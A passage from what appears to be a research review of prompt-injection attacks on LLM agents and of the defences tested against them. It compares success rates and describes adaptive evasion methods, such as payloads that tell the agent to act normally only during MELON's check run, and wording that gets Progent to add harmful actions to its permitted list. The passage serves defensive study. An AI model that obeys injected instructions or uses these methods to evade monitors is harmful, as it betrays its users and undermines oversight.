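The researchers tested the other eight defences on agents, using 80 AgentDojo cases. The static attack was AgentDojo's standard payload. These are the results for seven of them:

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
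| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The eighth, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers report a 2% success rate for static attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with the static payload and 96% with their search.

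The static attack also understated the risk when there was no defence. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, yet the search succeeded in 75% of the undefended cases. A defence tested only on GPT-5 Mini with the static payload would have seemed to stop every attack even if it did nothing. To see how much a defence helps, one must run the same strong attack with and without it. In that comparison, Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while PIGuard lowered the success rate by 29 percentage points. PIGuard also cut the share of user tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

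In their summary, Nasr and colleagues report that attack success rates against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. In their detailed results, the 1% figure comes from using Spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, so the low rate may not be due to Spotlighting alone. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting did very little even against static attacks.

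Some defences slowed the search even when they didn't stop it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. On the Llama model, Meta SecAlign's training raised the median from 14 to 37. These medians exclude cases where the search never succeeded. The extra queries matter a great deal to an attacker who can send only a few emails, but very little to one who has a copy of the agent.

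### People and automated search

The search and the human participants attacked 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. For each scenario, at least one person succeeded.

The collective result partly reflects how many people took part. Up to several hundred people could try the same scenario, while the search ran only once on each, even though the search's results varied widely from run to run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison shows that a defence can survive one run of an automated attack and still have weaknesses that people can find, but not that a typical person is a better attacker than the search.

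The competition also recorded the share of individual submissions that succeeded. For each defence, participants attacked the same scenario with and without it:

- With MELON, the success rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking, and also fell on four of the other five model settings.
- With Spotlighting, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4.

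These rates are rough because each defence had only one scenario, and participants earned prizes for shortening payloads that already worked, which adds easy successes to the count. But they show that a defence that fails against a crowd can still stop most individual attempts. For an attacker who can send only one message, the relevant figure is the rate per attempt.

### What knowledge of the defence adds

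The experiments on MELON come closest to separating the effect of feedback from the effect of knowledge. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags an injection, on the assumption that the tool results caused the call.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the static payload succeeded 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about how MELON works. It happened to find payloads that triggered the harmful call only in the normal run. When the researchers simulated an attacker who knew MELON's paper and code, the search quickly produced payloads instructing the agent to behave normally if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%.

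Knowledge of the defence therefore added 19 percentage points, or about 15 of the 80 cases, to a search that already had detailed feedback. The earlier rise, from 23% to 76%, reflects the search's extra attempts and the language model that wrote its payloads, as well as the feedback. The researchers report no test of an attacker with knowledge but no feedback, so it is unknown how often someone who had read about MELON could succeed by putting a conditional instruction in a single email.

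*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* offers another way to measure the effect of knowledge. Its attacker has white-box access to both the agent and the defence, and optimises a separate string for each of 100 InjecAgent cases. The eight defences are

- a classifier trained to detect injections
- a language model asked whether the text contains an injection
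- a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable
- a warning in the prompt
- markers around tool results
- a repeat of the user's request
- paraphrasing of outside content
- extra training on failed attacks

The optimised attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. The agents used two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the researchers did not test two of the prompt-based defences on Llama. With no defence, unoptimised attacks succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama.

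For two defences, the researchers also tried strings that they had optimised for the undefended agent:

| Defence | Agent | Optimised without the defence | Optimised for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

The researchers optimised both kinds of string using gradients from the agent, so optimisation alone does not explain the gap. The perplexity filter caught 65% of the strings from ordinary GCG, which are mostly gibberish. The researchers knew this would happen and switched to a method that writes more natural text, after which the filter caught about 1%. Switching requires knowing about the defence but not seeing the target's responses, so a blind attacker could do it too. The attacker would still need a suitable model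 to optimise the string against the agent.

The attacks did less well in the 16-case AgentDojo test described earlier. The researchers suspect that AgentDojo's longer inputs, which averaged 3,823 tokens compared with InjecAgent's 1,033, made optimisation harder. Tasks with several steps were difficult even within InjecAgent, where the attacker optimised each string only for the agent's first response. For data theft on Vicuna, optimisation raised the average success rate of the first step, finding the information, from 48% to 90%, but that of the second step, sending the information out, only from 64% to 75%.

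### Hand-written and optimised payloads

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, varied both the payload's design and the amount of optimisation. They tested StruQ and SecAlign (the predecessor of Meta SecAlign) on versions of Llama 3 8B.

Both defences use special tokens to separate instructions from data, and delete those tokens from incoming text. The defence-aware attack replaces them with the tokens that the model represents most similarly. The researchers tried this with a hand-written payload and with one that GCG had optimised on the defended model. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the model carried out the attacker's task:

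| Defence | Hand-written, standard | Hand-written, defence-aware | Optimised, standard | Optimised, defence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Against SecAlign, knowing the defence did not help the hand-written payload but nearly doubled the score of the optimised one. Jia and colleagues suggest that the defence-aware payload was too long for the model to process well, since it had about twice as many tokens. Optimisation could correct for such problems because it measured the effect of each change. An attacker may therefore need feedback, or a good surrogate, to turn a sound idea about a defence into a working payload.

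The optimised results cover only 50 cases, compared with 4,900 for the hand-written payloads. They also assume white-box access to the defended model.

The researchers also attacked Attention Tracker, a detector that looks for signs that a model's attention has shifted from the user's instruction to an injected one. It caught every standard attack in one benchmark, but missed 66% of attacks after the researchers optimised the text before the injected instruction, and 96% after they optimised the instruction as well. Every payload that got past the detector also made the model, which had only 1.5 billion parameters, do what the attacker wanted.

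Optimised payloads can also get past defences that the attacker did not plan for. *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) tested payloads optimised on five examples against five defences that try to isolate or neutralise malicious text. Most of the time, the payloads still worked without being adapted to the defences. When the researchers adapted the payloads to the defences using expectation over transformation, the success rate rose above the level without a defence.

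### New fixed attacks

A defence can fail a new test even if the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. StruQ and SecAlign's developers had tested them mainly with one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues used a much wider range of tasks. They also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to give some instructions priority over others. An existing hand-written attack, neither optimised nor designed for that defence, scored 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.75 on the other.

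Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand. They kept the attacker's goal, the tool and the position of the payload, but presented the harmful action as one step in a plausible workflow, after several ordinary ones. Successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 of the 48 against Meta SecAlign, from 7 to 16 against PIGuard, and from 4 to 26 against another defence, TSGuard.

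The rewritten attacks are still a fixed set, and the researchers don't describe revising the wording after seeing how each defence responded. A new attack can therefore succeed far more often than those in an old static test without using feedback, if the old payloads were crude or the developers trained the defence on similar ones. A blind attacker can exploit this by making an injection look like ordinary business text.

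Training against new attacks as they appear might produce a more general defence. Nasr and colleagues say that in image classification, training against attacks gave meaningful robustness only when developers optimised those attacks during training. CODEL follows this approach by repeatedly searching for payloads that beat the current model and training the model on them. Yang and colleagues report that this cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2% on public benchmarks. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also had good benchmark results, so these figures alone don't show whether CODEL would withstand a new attacker.

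### Limits on what the agent may do

Some defences, such as Progent and CaMeL, restrict what an agent can do after it reads a payload. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls these system-level defences because they enforce security outside the language model, for example by checking tool calls against a policy or tracking where information came from.

Suppose the system uses the user's request u to fix a set of permitted actions, A(u), before the agent reads any outside content. Ordinary software then blocks everything else. If the attacker's goal requires an action a that is not in A(u), then

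s(p, θ) = 0 for every payload p

where s(p, θ) is, as before, the chance that payload p works in situation θ, which now includes the request. The attack success rate can't exceed the share of cases in which a is permitted. If that share is 4%, the ceiling is 4% after one attempt and still 4% after 800. A text filter offers no such guarantee, because the attacker can ask for the same payment in countless ways and needs only one that gets past the filter and persuades the agent.

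For example, if a subscriber asks for a summary of the morning's emails, the policy might allow the agent to read messages but not to send money. No wording of the newsletter could then cause a payment. The pineapple prank would still work, because it changes only the text of the summary and needs no tool. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly say it is not meant to prevent attacks of this kind.

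Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests for much the same reason. These systems plan the agent's actions before it reads the payload, so the attack could not succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues propose testing such defences on tasks where the right action depends partly on what the agent reads. Narisetty and colleagues describe one such task, in which the agent reads an email and adds an event to the calendar if the email is a meeting request. The agent can do this task only if the sender can influence its actions.

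The ceiling also holds only while the policy stays fixed. By default, Progent lets a language model widen the policy in response to what the agent reads, so the payload can influence A(u). DRIFT uses a language model to check whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so the attacker can try to manipulate that model too.

### An attack on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues aimed at the part of Progent that can change the policy. Their payload presents the harmful action as a routine step that somebody has already authorised, so that the language model will add it to the permitted actions. They tested it in AgentDojo on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, and used the same small model to update the policy. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three runs:

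| Tasks | No defence, standard payload | Progent, standard payload | Progent, defence-aware payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the attack was weak. The researchers call it adaptive because they designed it with knowledge of the defence. However, they wrote one template by hand and did not revise it when it failed, so the attack was open-loop.

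The gentler wording may also have made the agent itself less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues raise this possibility, but they did not test it by trying the new template on an undefended agent. If the template also succeeded much less often than the standard payload there, the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% would be weak evidence about Progent.

The repeated runs used the same eight user requests in each set of tasks, so the small differences between runs show that the result is repeatable on those requests, not that it holds for others. The workspace tasks lower the averages because the agent ignored every injection in them, even without a defence. Excluding those tasks, the three averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

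In this test, the agent completed 45.2% of user tasks under attack without Progent and 27.1% with it, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The study has not been peer reviewed, and its authors work for LaunchSafe, a company whose own security tools use the same general approach. However, their results agree with those of Progent's developers, who reported that adaptive attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

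### Closed-loop tests of action limits

AutoDojo tested four such systems with closed-loop attacks, and they mostly resisted them, as the earlier results for GPT-4o-mini showed. DRIFT was a partial exception. AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against it from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Unlike text filters, these systems did not become much easier to attack when the user's request was vague. For Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the attack success rate stayed at or below 11% however much the user left open. Ma and colleagues explain that when a request names no action, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read information. This blocks the attacker, but it can also stop the agent from doing what the user wanted, such as completing the items on a to-do list.

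Defences can also stop agents from completing users' tasks, and the size of this effect varies widely. CaMeL caused the largest drop in task completion of any defence on four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. CaMeL's developers, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, reported a much smaller drop for an agent built on OpenAI's o3, which completed 84% of tasks under attack without CaMeL and 77% with it.

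AutoDojo's attacker learned only whether each attempt succeeded and did not know which defence was in place. The attacker in the Progent reproduction knew the defence but had no feedback. The strongest attack on MELON combined detailed feedback with full knowledge of the policy, which neither of these tests did. A search with several hundred attempts against Progent would help show whether the attack's low success rate is the highest an attacker can reach or only the result of trying one payload.

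Both tests also use goals that the benchmark sets in advance. If the policy forbids the required action, the attack counts as a failure, but a real attacker could choose a different goal. For instance, an agent that is allowed to pay bills might pay a false one unless the defence also checks where the account number came from. Narisetty and colleagues propose white-box optimisation and attacks that use only authorised actions as the next experiments.

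Other attacks avoid the forbidden action altogether. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which leaks private information through errors the attacker triggers. CaMeL can also ask the user to approve an action when the policy can't decide. An attacker might try to make that request look routine to a user who has already approved many others that day.

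## Does hiding the model's responses protect it?

If attackers learn from an agent's responses, its developer can try to make those responses less useful to them. Jailbreakers are users, so anything the developer hides from them is hidden from honest users too. Someone who plants an injection is an outsider, so the developer can hide the agent's responses from them and still show them to the user. For example, if a newsletter contains an injection, an email agent can show its owner a full record of what it read and did while sending nothing to the newsletter's author.

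| Measure | What the attacker loses | Cost to honest users | Attackers it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return less detail | Scores, reasons for refusal, near misses | Fewer explanations and error messages | Those who revise payloads after reading replies |
| Limit attempts | Later attempts and anything they would reveal | Heavy users reach the limit | Those who rely on many weak payloads |
| Link attempts across sessions | A fresh start after each failure | Stored records and false alarms | Those who send many similar attempts |
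| Randomise the defence | Knowledge of which version they will face next | Inconsistent behaviour | Those who tune a payload to one version |
| Change the defence often | The value of old results | New faults after each change | Slow attackers, and those reusing old payloads |
| Return misleading responses | Confidence that a success is real | False answers for users wrongly suspected | Automated attackers that judge success from text |

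### Returning less detail

*CoER* (2026) directly tests what an injection attacker loses without feedback. A trained attacker model made up to three injections per case against an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The researchers withheld different parts of what the attacker normally sees and ran each version on 1,187 cases.

| What the attacker model saw | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
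| Everything | 38.8% |
| Everything except the agent's updated behaviour | 36.8% |
| A history from other tasks instead of its own | 36.0% |
| Everything except its own earlier payloads | 35.8% |
| No history and no record of the agent's actions | 29.6% |

Without any feedback, the attacker still succeeded about three quarters as often as it did with full feedback. When only the agent's updated behaviour was hidden, the attacker had about 23 fewer successes out of 460. That difference could be chance, because the researchers ran each version once. The attacker without feedback also couldn't see its own earlier payloads, so it may have repeated itself. If it had learned to rely on feedback in training, hiding feedback might make less difference to an attacker trained without it.

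Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that even a plain refusal helps the attacker. They looked at successful attacks by PAIR, which rewrites a jailbreak after each reply, against a filter on the user's messages. Of these attacks, 12% had succeeded by the first step, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and all by the fifth. The figure reaches 100% because the sample included only successful attacks. The test did not compare PAIR with an attacker who made the same number of attempts without seeing the refusals. If every refusal is identical, the fixed-list result implies that an attacker with one target could have planned the same sequence without seeing the refusals.

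### Limiting attempts

A limit on attempts can help even if the attacker learns nothing from them. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the defender notices with probability d and shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + d − pd)

If p is 1%, an attacker who always goes unnoticed will eventually succeed. If the defender notices 1% of failures, the chance of success falls to about 50%, and at 10% it falls to about 9%. But an attacker with ten accounts that the defender can't connect has that 9% chance with each, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62%.

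An email agent can limit how many messages it reads from one unknown sender with little inconvenience to its owner. Attempts through web pages are harder to limit, because each one happens when some user's agent visits the page. The developer would have to count visits across all its users, and a popular legitimate page would reach any limit before an attacker's page did.

### Linking related attempts

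Most of the evidence on linking an attacker's attempts to one another comes from older research on image classifiers. An attacker who alters a picture by trial and error usually sends thousands of nearly identical versions. A stateful defence records past queries and looks for these near copies.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed an early version of this defence. Li, Shan and colleagues compared it with their own system in *Blacklight* (2020) and found that it flagged less than 2% of the queries in an attack, because it cleared its records after each detection and relied on banning the account. Attackers who carried on from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

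Blacklight reduces each image to 50 short codes and flags the image if more than half of its codes match those of an earlier image from any user. It rejects flagged queries without banning the sender, so an honest user who sets off a false alarm loses one answer rather than their account. In tests on four sets of images, it detected all five kinds of attack, four of them within about seven queries on average. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, and fewer than 0.1% of honest queries set off a false alarm.

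Clearing the records gives an attacker a fresh start, so Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who waited for each reset. With daily resets, the fastest of these attacks would have taken about three years.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues then broke Blacklight and three similar defences in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Their attack uses each rejection to infer what the detector classes as similar. At least one version of the attack succeeded 99% of the time or more against each defence tested, on every set of images and in a test on malware. The defences did make attackers send more queries. One attack on small photographs needed about 1,500 queries against Blacklight and about 900 against an undefended classifier. At commercial services' prices, the extra queries cost less than a dollar in that case and about $18 in the most expensive one.

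Making the detector stricter mainly hurt honest users. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of honest queries, but every version of the attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derive upper limits on how well a broad class of these detectors can catch attacks without also flagging honest queries.

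There is a little evidence on text. One attack swaps synonyms in film reviews to mislead a classifier. Feng and colleagues confirmed that Blacklight reduced that attack's success rate from 100% to zero on 100 samples. A preliminary version of their own attack then succeeded 78% of the time.

Similarity is a poorer clue for an email agent. An altered picture has to stay close to the original, but an attacker can write fifty injections that share little wording. Honest emails are also often near copies of each other, such as a newsletter sent to every subscriber. A useful record would have to cover suspected injections whatever their wording, so the agent or a filter would have to recognise some of them. Still, in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers won far fewer battles against defenders that remembered earlier rounds.

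### Randomising and changing the defence

A developer can run several versions of a defence and choose one at random for each message. In the earlier example, the agent has 20 possible configurations, each payload works on only one of them, and an attacker who reads the first reply always succeeds with the second message. If the agent instead picks a new configuration at random for each message, the attacker can't use the first reply to predict the next configuration, and the chance of succeeding within two messages falls to about 10%.

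The protection weakens with repeated attempts. If the configuration is picked at random each time, a payload that works on only one of the 20 has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A payload that works on all of them succeeds on the first attempt. The developer also has to test all 20 configurations on ordinary tasks, and a user's request may work one day and fail the next.

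Random answers can themselves cause errors. Feng and colleagues consider an image classifier that answers suspicious queries with random labels. An attacker could submit an unaltered picture twice and get a wrong label without fooling the classifier. An honest user whose query looked suspicious could also get a wrong label. The researchers add that an attacker might recognise random answers by their distribution.

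Changing the defence over time makes an attacker's old results less useful, but only if the change affects whatever the payload exploits. The attack prepared against Muse-Spark, for example, kept most of its success after Meta updated the model. Frequent changes also leave less time to test each version before release.

### Misleading responses

Zhao and colleagues built a defence called ProAct, which tries to make an automated jailbreaker stop before it succeeds. When the model refuses a request, ProAct writes a harmless response that looks like a successful jailbreak, such as a meaningless string presented as encoded instructions. A second language model judges whether the response looks convincing, and ProAct revises it until it does or the attempts run out. The attacker's judge then often records the fake response as a success, which ends the search.

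These are the attack success rates on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, for two of the six models tested:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-32B | With ProAct | GPT-5-mini | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 46% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| TAP | 67% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| DAGR | 85% | 38% | 32% | 3% |
| X-Teaming | 99% | 64% | 54% | 29% |

X-Teaming, which spreads its attack over a whole conversation, lost the least on Qwen. Much of the protection came from false success, where the attacker's judge accepts a fake as a success and the attack stops. On another benchmark, this accounted for an average of 69% of the successful defences.

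ProAct and the attackers mostly used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, which may have made the fakes more convincing to the attackers' judges. But in a separate test of 100 fakes, a judge built on GPT-5 gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance. The attack methods ran at their original settings, so the results don't show how well an attacker who expects fakes would do.

Zhao and colleagues measured ProAct's effect on honest users by counting extra tokens and running an instruction-following test, on which ProAct made no difference to the scores. Neither measure covers people whose harmless requests the model wrongly refuses. With ProAct, these people may get a confident but meaningless answer instead of a refusal they would recognise.

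An attacker can respond with a stricter judge, as *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains, but a stricter judge may also reject real successes. Let s be the share of attempts that really succeed, γ the share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes, and β the share of real successes that it misses. The share of apparent successes that are real is

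s(1 − β) / [s(1 − β) + (1 − s)γ]

Suppose 2% of attempts succeed. If the judge accepts every success and half of the failures, only about 4% of the attempts it accepts are real successes, so a person would have to check about 25 to find one. If a stricter judge accepts 70% of successes and 5% of failures, that share rises to 22%. The attacker then has fewer results to check but loses 30% of the working attacks.

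*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four cooperating agents to delay suspected jailbreakers and give them vague or misleading answers. On four models, including the now-obsolete GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attack success rate was 37% to 64% lower than with the strongest competing defence. The researchers report that attackers needed 39% to 62% more effort than against other defences on GPT-3.5, which is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that attackers use 19.8 times as many computational resources. Each exchange takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds. Honest conversations still received good quality scores, but the main results don't include scores for the same models without the defence.

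Misdirection may also work against AI agents that break into computer systems. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) tests decoys that lead such attackers into an isolated imitation of the real system. In two experiments, one version of the defence prevented a compromise in 15 tasks where the undefended system was compromised, and there were no tasks where only the defended system was compromised. Each task ran once per condition. The paper does not compare the decoys with blocking the same suspicious requests, so the benefit of deception over blocking is unknown.

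Faking a successful attack is less useful against many indirect injections. A defence can imitate the text a jailbreaker wants, but an attacker whose injection requests a payment will notice that no money has arrived. A developer could fake a reply or a visit to a link, but only by contacting the attacker, which reveals that an agent read the payload.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. A leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. By this standard, a defence is poor if it works only while attackers don't understand it. Attackers can read published research, test a product they have bought, or find a weakness without learning the design, as happened in the first search against MELON.

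*AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a defence that rewrites the user's prompt according to a rule. The paper does not claim that the defence withstands an attacker who knows the rule, and it tests only fixed attacks from someone unaware of the defence. The rule could serve as a secret key if the developer can replace it easily and the defence works equally well with the new one.

Blacklight comes closer to Kerckhoffs's standard, because Li and colleagues' tests included attackers who knew every setting except a random value that changes at each reset. Feng and colleagues still beat it without even knowing which defence was in place, because they could learn enough from its rejections to work around the secret value.

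The objection applies to some measures in this section more than others. Limiting attempts and not replying to strangers work just as well when everyone knows about them. Random choice can also remain effective when attackers know about it, if nobody can predict the next draw. Misleading responses lose some of their effect once attackers expect them, but attackers still have to spend time checking them.

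Even if a determined attacker eventually succeeds, slowing the attack gives the defender more time to notice the attempts and fix the weakness, and some attackers will give up. The benefit depends on the size of the delay. An extra dollar's worth of queries will deter almost nobody, while a three-year wait will deter most people, at least until someone finds a faster attack. If a developer reports how many more queries or how much more money or time an attack takes, buyers can judge whether the delay is enough for them. Calling the result robustness would suggest that the payload itself no longer works.

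### Attacks that need no response

Hiding the model's responses doesn't affect the pineapple prank, because the newsletter's author never received any. The payload's chance of success depends on how well its author tested it elsewhere, as with SAVOR's single attempts.

Stateful defences keep a record of past queries, but they can't link an attack's early drafts to its final version if the attacker tested the drafts somewhere else. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* therefore combines its detector with a separate defence against transferred attacks, and Li and colleagues recommend doing the same with Blacklight to stop attacks built on substitute models.

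A developer also can't hide a success that reaches the attacker directly, such as a payment or a stolen file. The agent has to block the action, for example by refusing to contact unapproved addresses. That stops both the theft and the feedback, but the owner must approve each new contact, and some web pages and emails may not load properly.

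## Which attacker should a security test assume?

Before testing an email agent, a developer has to decide what the simulated attacker can see, know and do. An attacker who has the model's internals and a description of every filter will usually succeed more often than one who knows as little as the newsletter's author. Researchers disagree about which attacker makes the test more useful.

### The case for realistic attackers

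*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that this is why security teams have given little priority to defences against elaborate ones. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by the kind of input that researchers compute. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked more closely at a few of the others and found tricks that have been known for decades.

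Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers will choose the working method that takes the least money and effort, so developers should deal with the most likely attacks first. Researchers usually measure this in queries, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence has value even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

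They also want tests to cover the whole system, not just the model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has early layers meant to block mass attempts, and it does not return its verdict immediately, so a spammer has little feedback to learn from.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it, so the most practical attacks are blind changes that need no knowledge of the model.

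Ma and colleagues take a milder position on testing AI agents. They call worst-case testing valuable but object that people often helped produce the attacks, which makes the tests hard to repeat or scale. They also describe the attacker in the tests by Nasr and colleagues as white-box. This is only partly accurate because the search that beat most of the agent defences used outputs and detector scores but not the model's weights.

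### The case for the strongest attacker

A developer can't choose who attacks a product, and attackers improve. OpenAI says in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it expects attackers to keep adapting and wants to find new attacks before they appear outside the company. One skilled attacker may also be enough to put a product at risk, since others can copy a payload that works.

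Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, argue that a resourceful attacker who knows which defence a product uses will optimise against it, so a test must do the same. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole system's design and can revise payloads, but does not control the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. Narisetty and colleagues also say that a fixed benchmark measures resistance to known attacks, and that readers have misread its results as showing resistance to attackers.

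*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they could run much the same search as GCG by trying random changes and keeping the best. The paper doesn't test this assumption, but Hofer and colleagues' test of random swaps supports it, at least for an attacker who can see the model's probabilities.

### How the two sides answer each other

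People who favour worst-case tests can reply that an attacker who won't see the target's responses can still rehearse the attack beforehand, which needn't be expensive. Shi, Lin and colleagues estimated that a highly successful payload against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to build.

The best counterargument is that a worst-case success rate doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed in practice. If a search with hundreds of attempts beats nearly every defence, its results give little help in choosing between them. Such a search broke the MELON defence, yet MELON made individual submissions by people far less likely to succeed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That reduction matters a great deal if most attackers send only one email.

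Neither side can show how capable today's attackers are. In their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Surveys of live web pages don't establish how capable injection attackers are either.

A developer can choose a test based on the decision it will inform, without first settling which attacker security tests should assume in general. If the decision is whether an agent may move money without approval, the developer needs to know whether any feasible attack works. Estimating next month's incidents requires knowing how often ordinary payloads work.

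### How Google tests Gemini

In Google DeepMind's tests, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that contains a payload. The attacker wants the agent to send out a private detail from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number, but knows neither the detail nor the conversation. The researchers therefore invented 2,000 conversations for each scenario and split them into training, validation and test sets. The search for an effective payload tries each candidate on a random batch of 25 to 50 training conversations, and the researchers report the best payload's success rate on conversations the search has not used.

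They ran three searches:

- Actor-Critic has one model propose payloads and another suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini makes the tool call the attacker wants.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a payload and keeps them if that probability rises.
- TAP sees only Gemini's output.

TAP normally uses a model to rate each response, but the rating models had trouble ranking failures. For example, Gemini might call the right tool but leave a placeholder where the passport number should be. The researchers instead counted the edits needed to turn Gemini's output into the desired call.

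This is rehearsal followed by an open-loop attack, because the payload stays the same across the test conversations. The test favours the attacker in other ways. It has no monitoring or limit on attempts, the agent always retrieves the payload, and the model runs without the product's other safeguards. The researchers also pick the best payload by its score on the test conversations, which an attacker couldn't do with real victims.

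Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind. Payloads optimised on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran new searches directly on Gemini 2.5, without external defences:

| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
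| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The 18% comes from a different mix of tools and private details, so it isn't strictly comparable with the table. Even so, Shi, Lin and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested only the old payloads. TAP, the search with the least feedback, was the most successful in every column, so an outsider who can see only outputs is not necessarily a weak attacker.

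Optimising against a defence didn't always help. The researchers tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 with all three searches. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, payloads optimised with the defence in place did at least as well as payloads optimised without it, and in the other eight they did worse. The researchers suspect that some defences left the model vulnerable but made the scores too noisy to guide a search.

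### OpenAI's trained attacker

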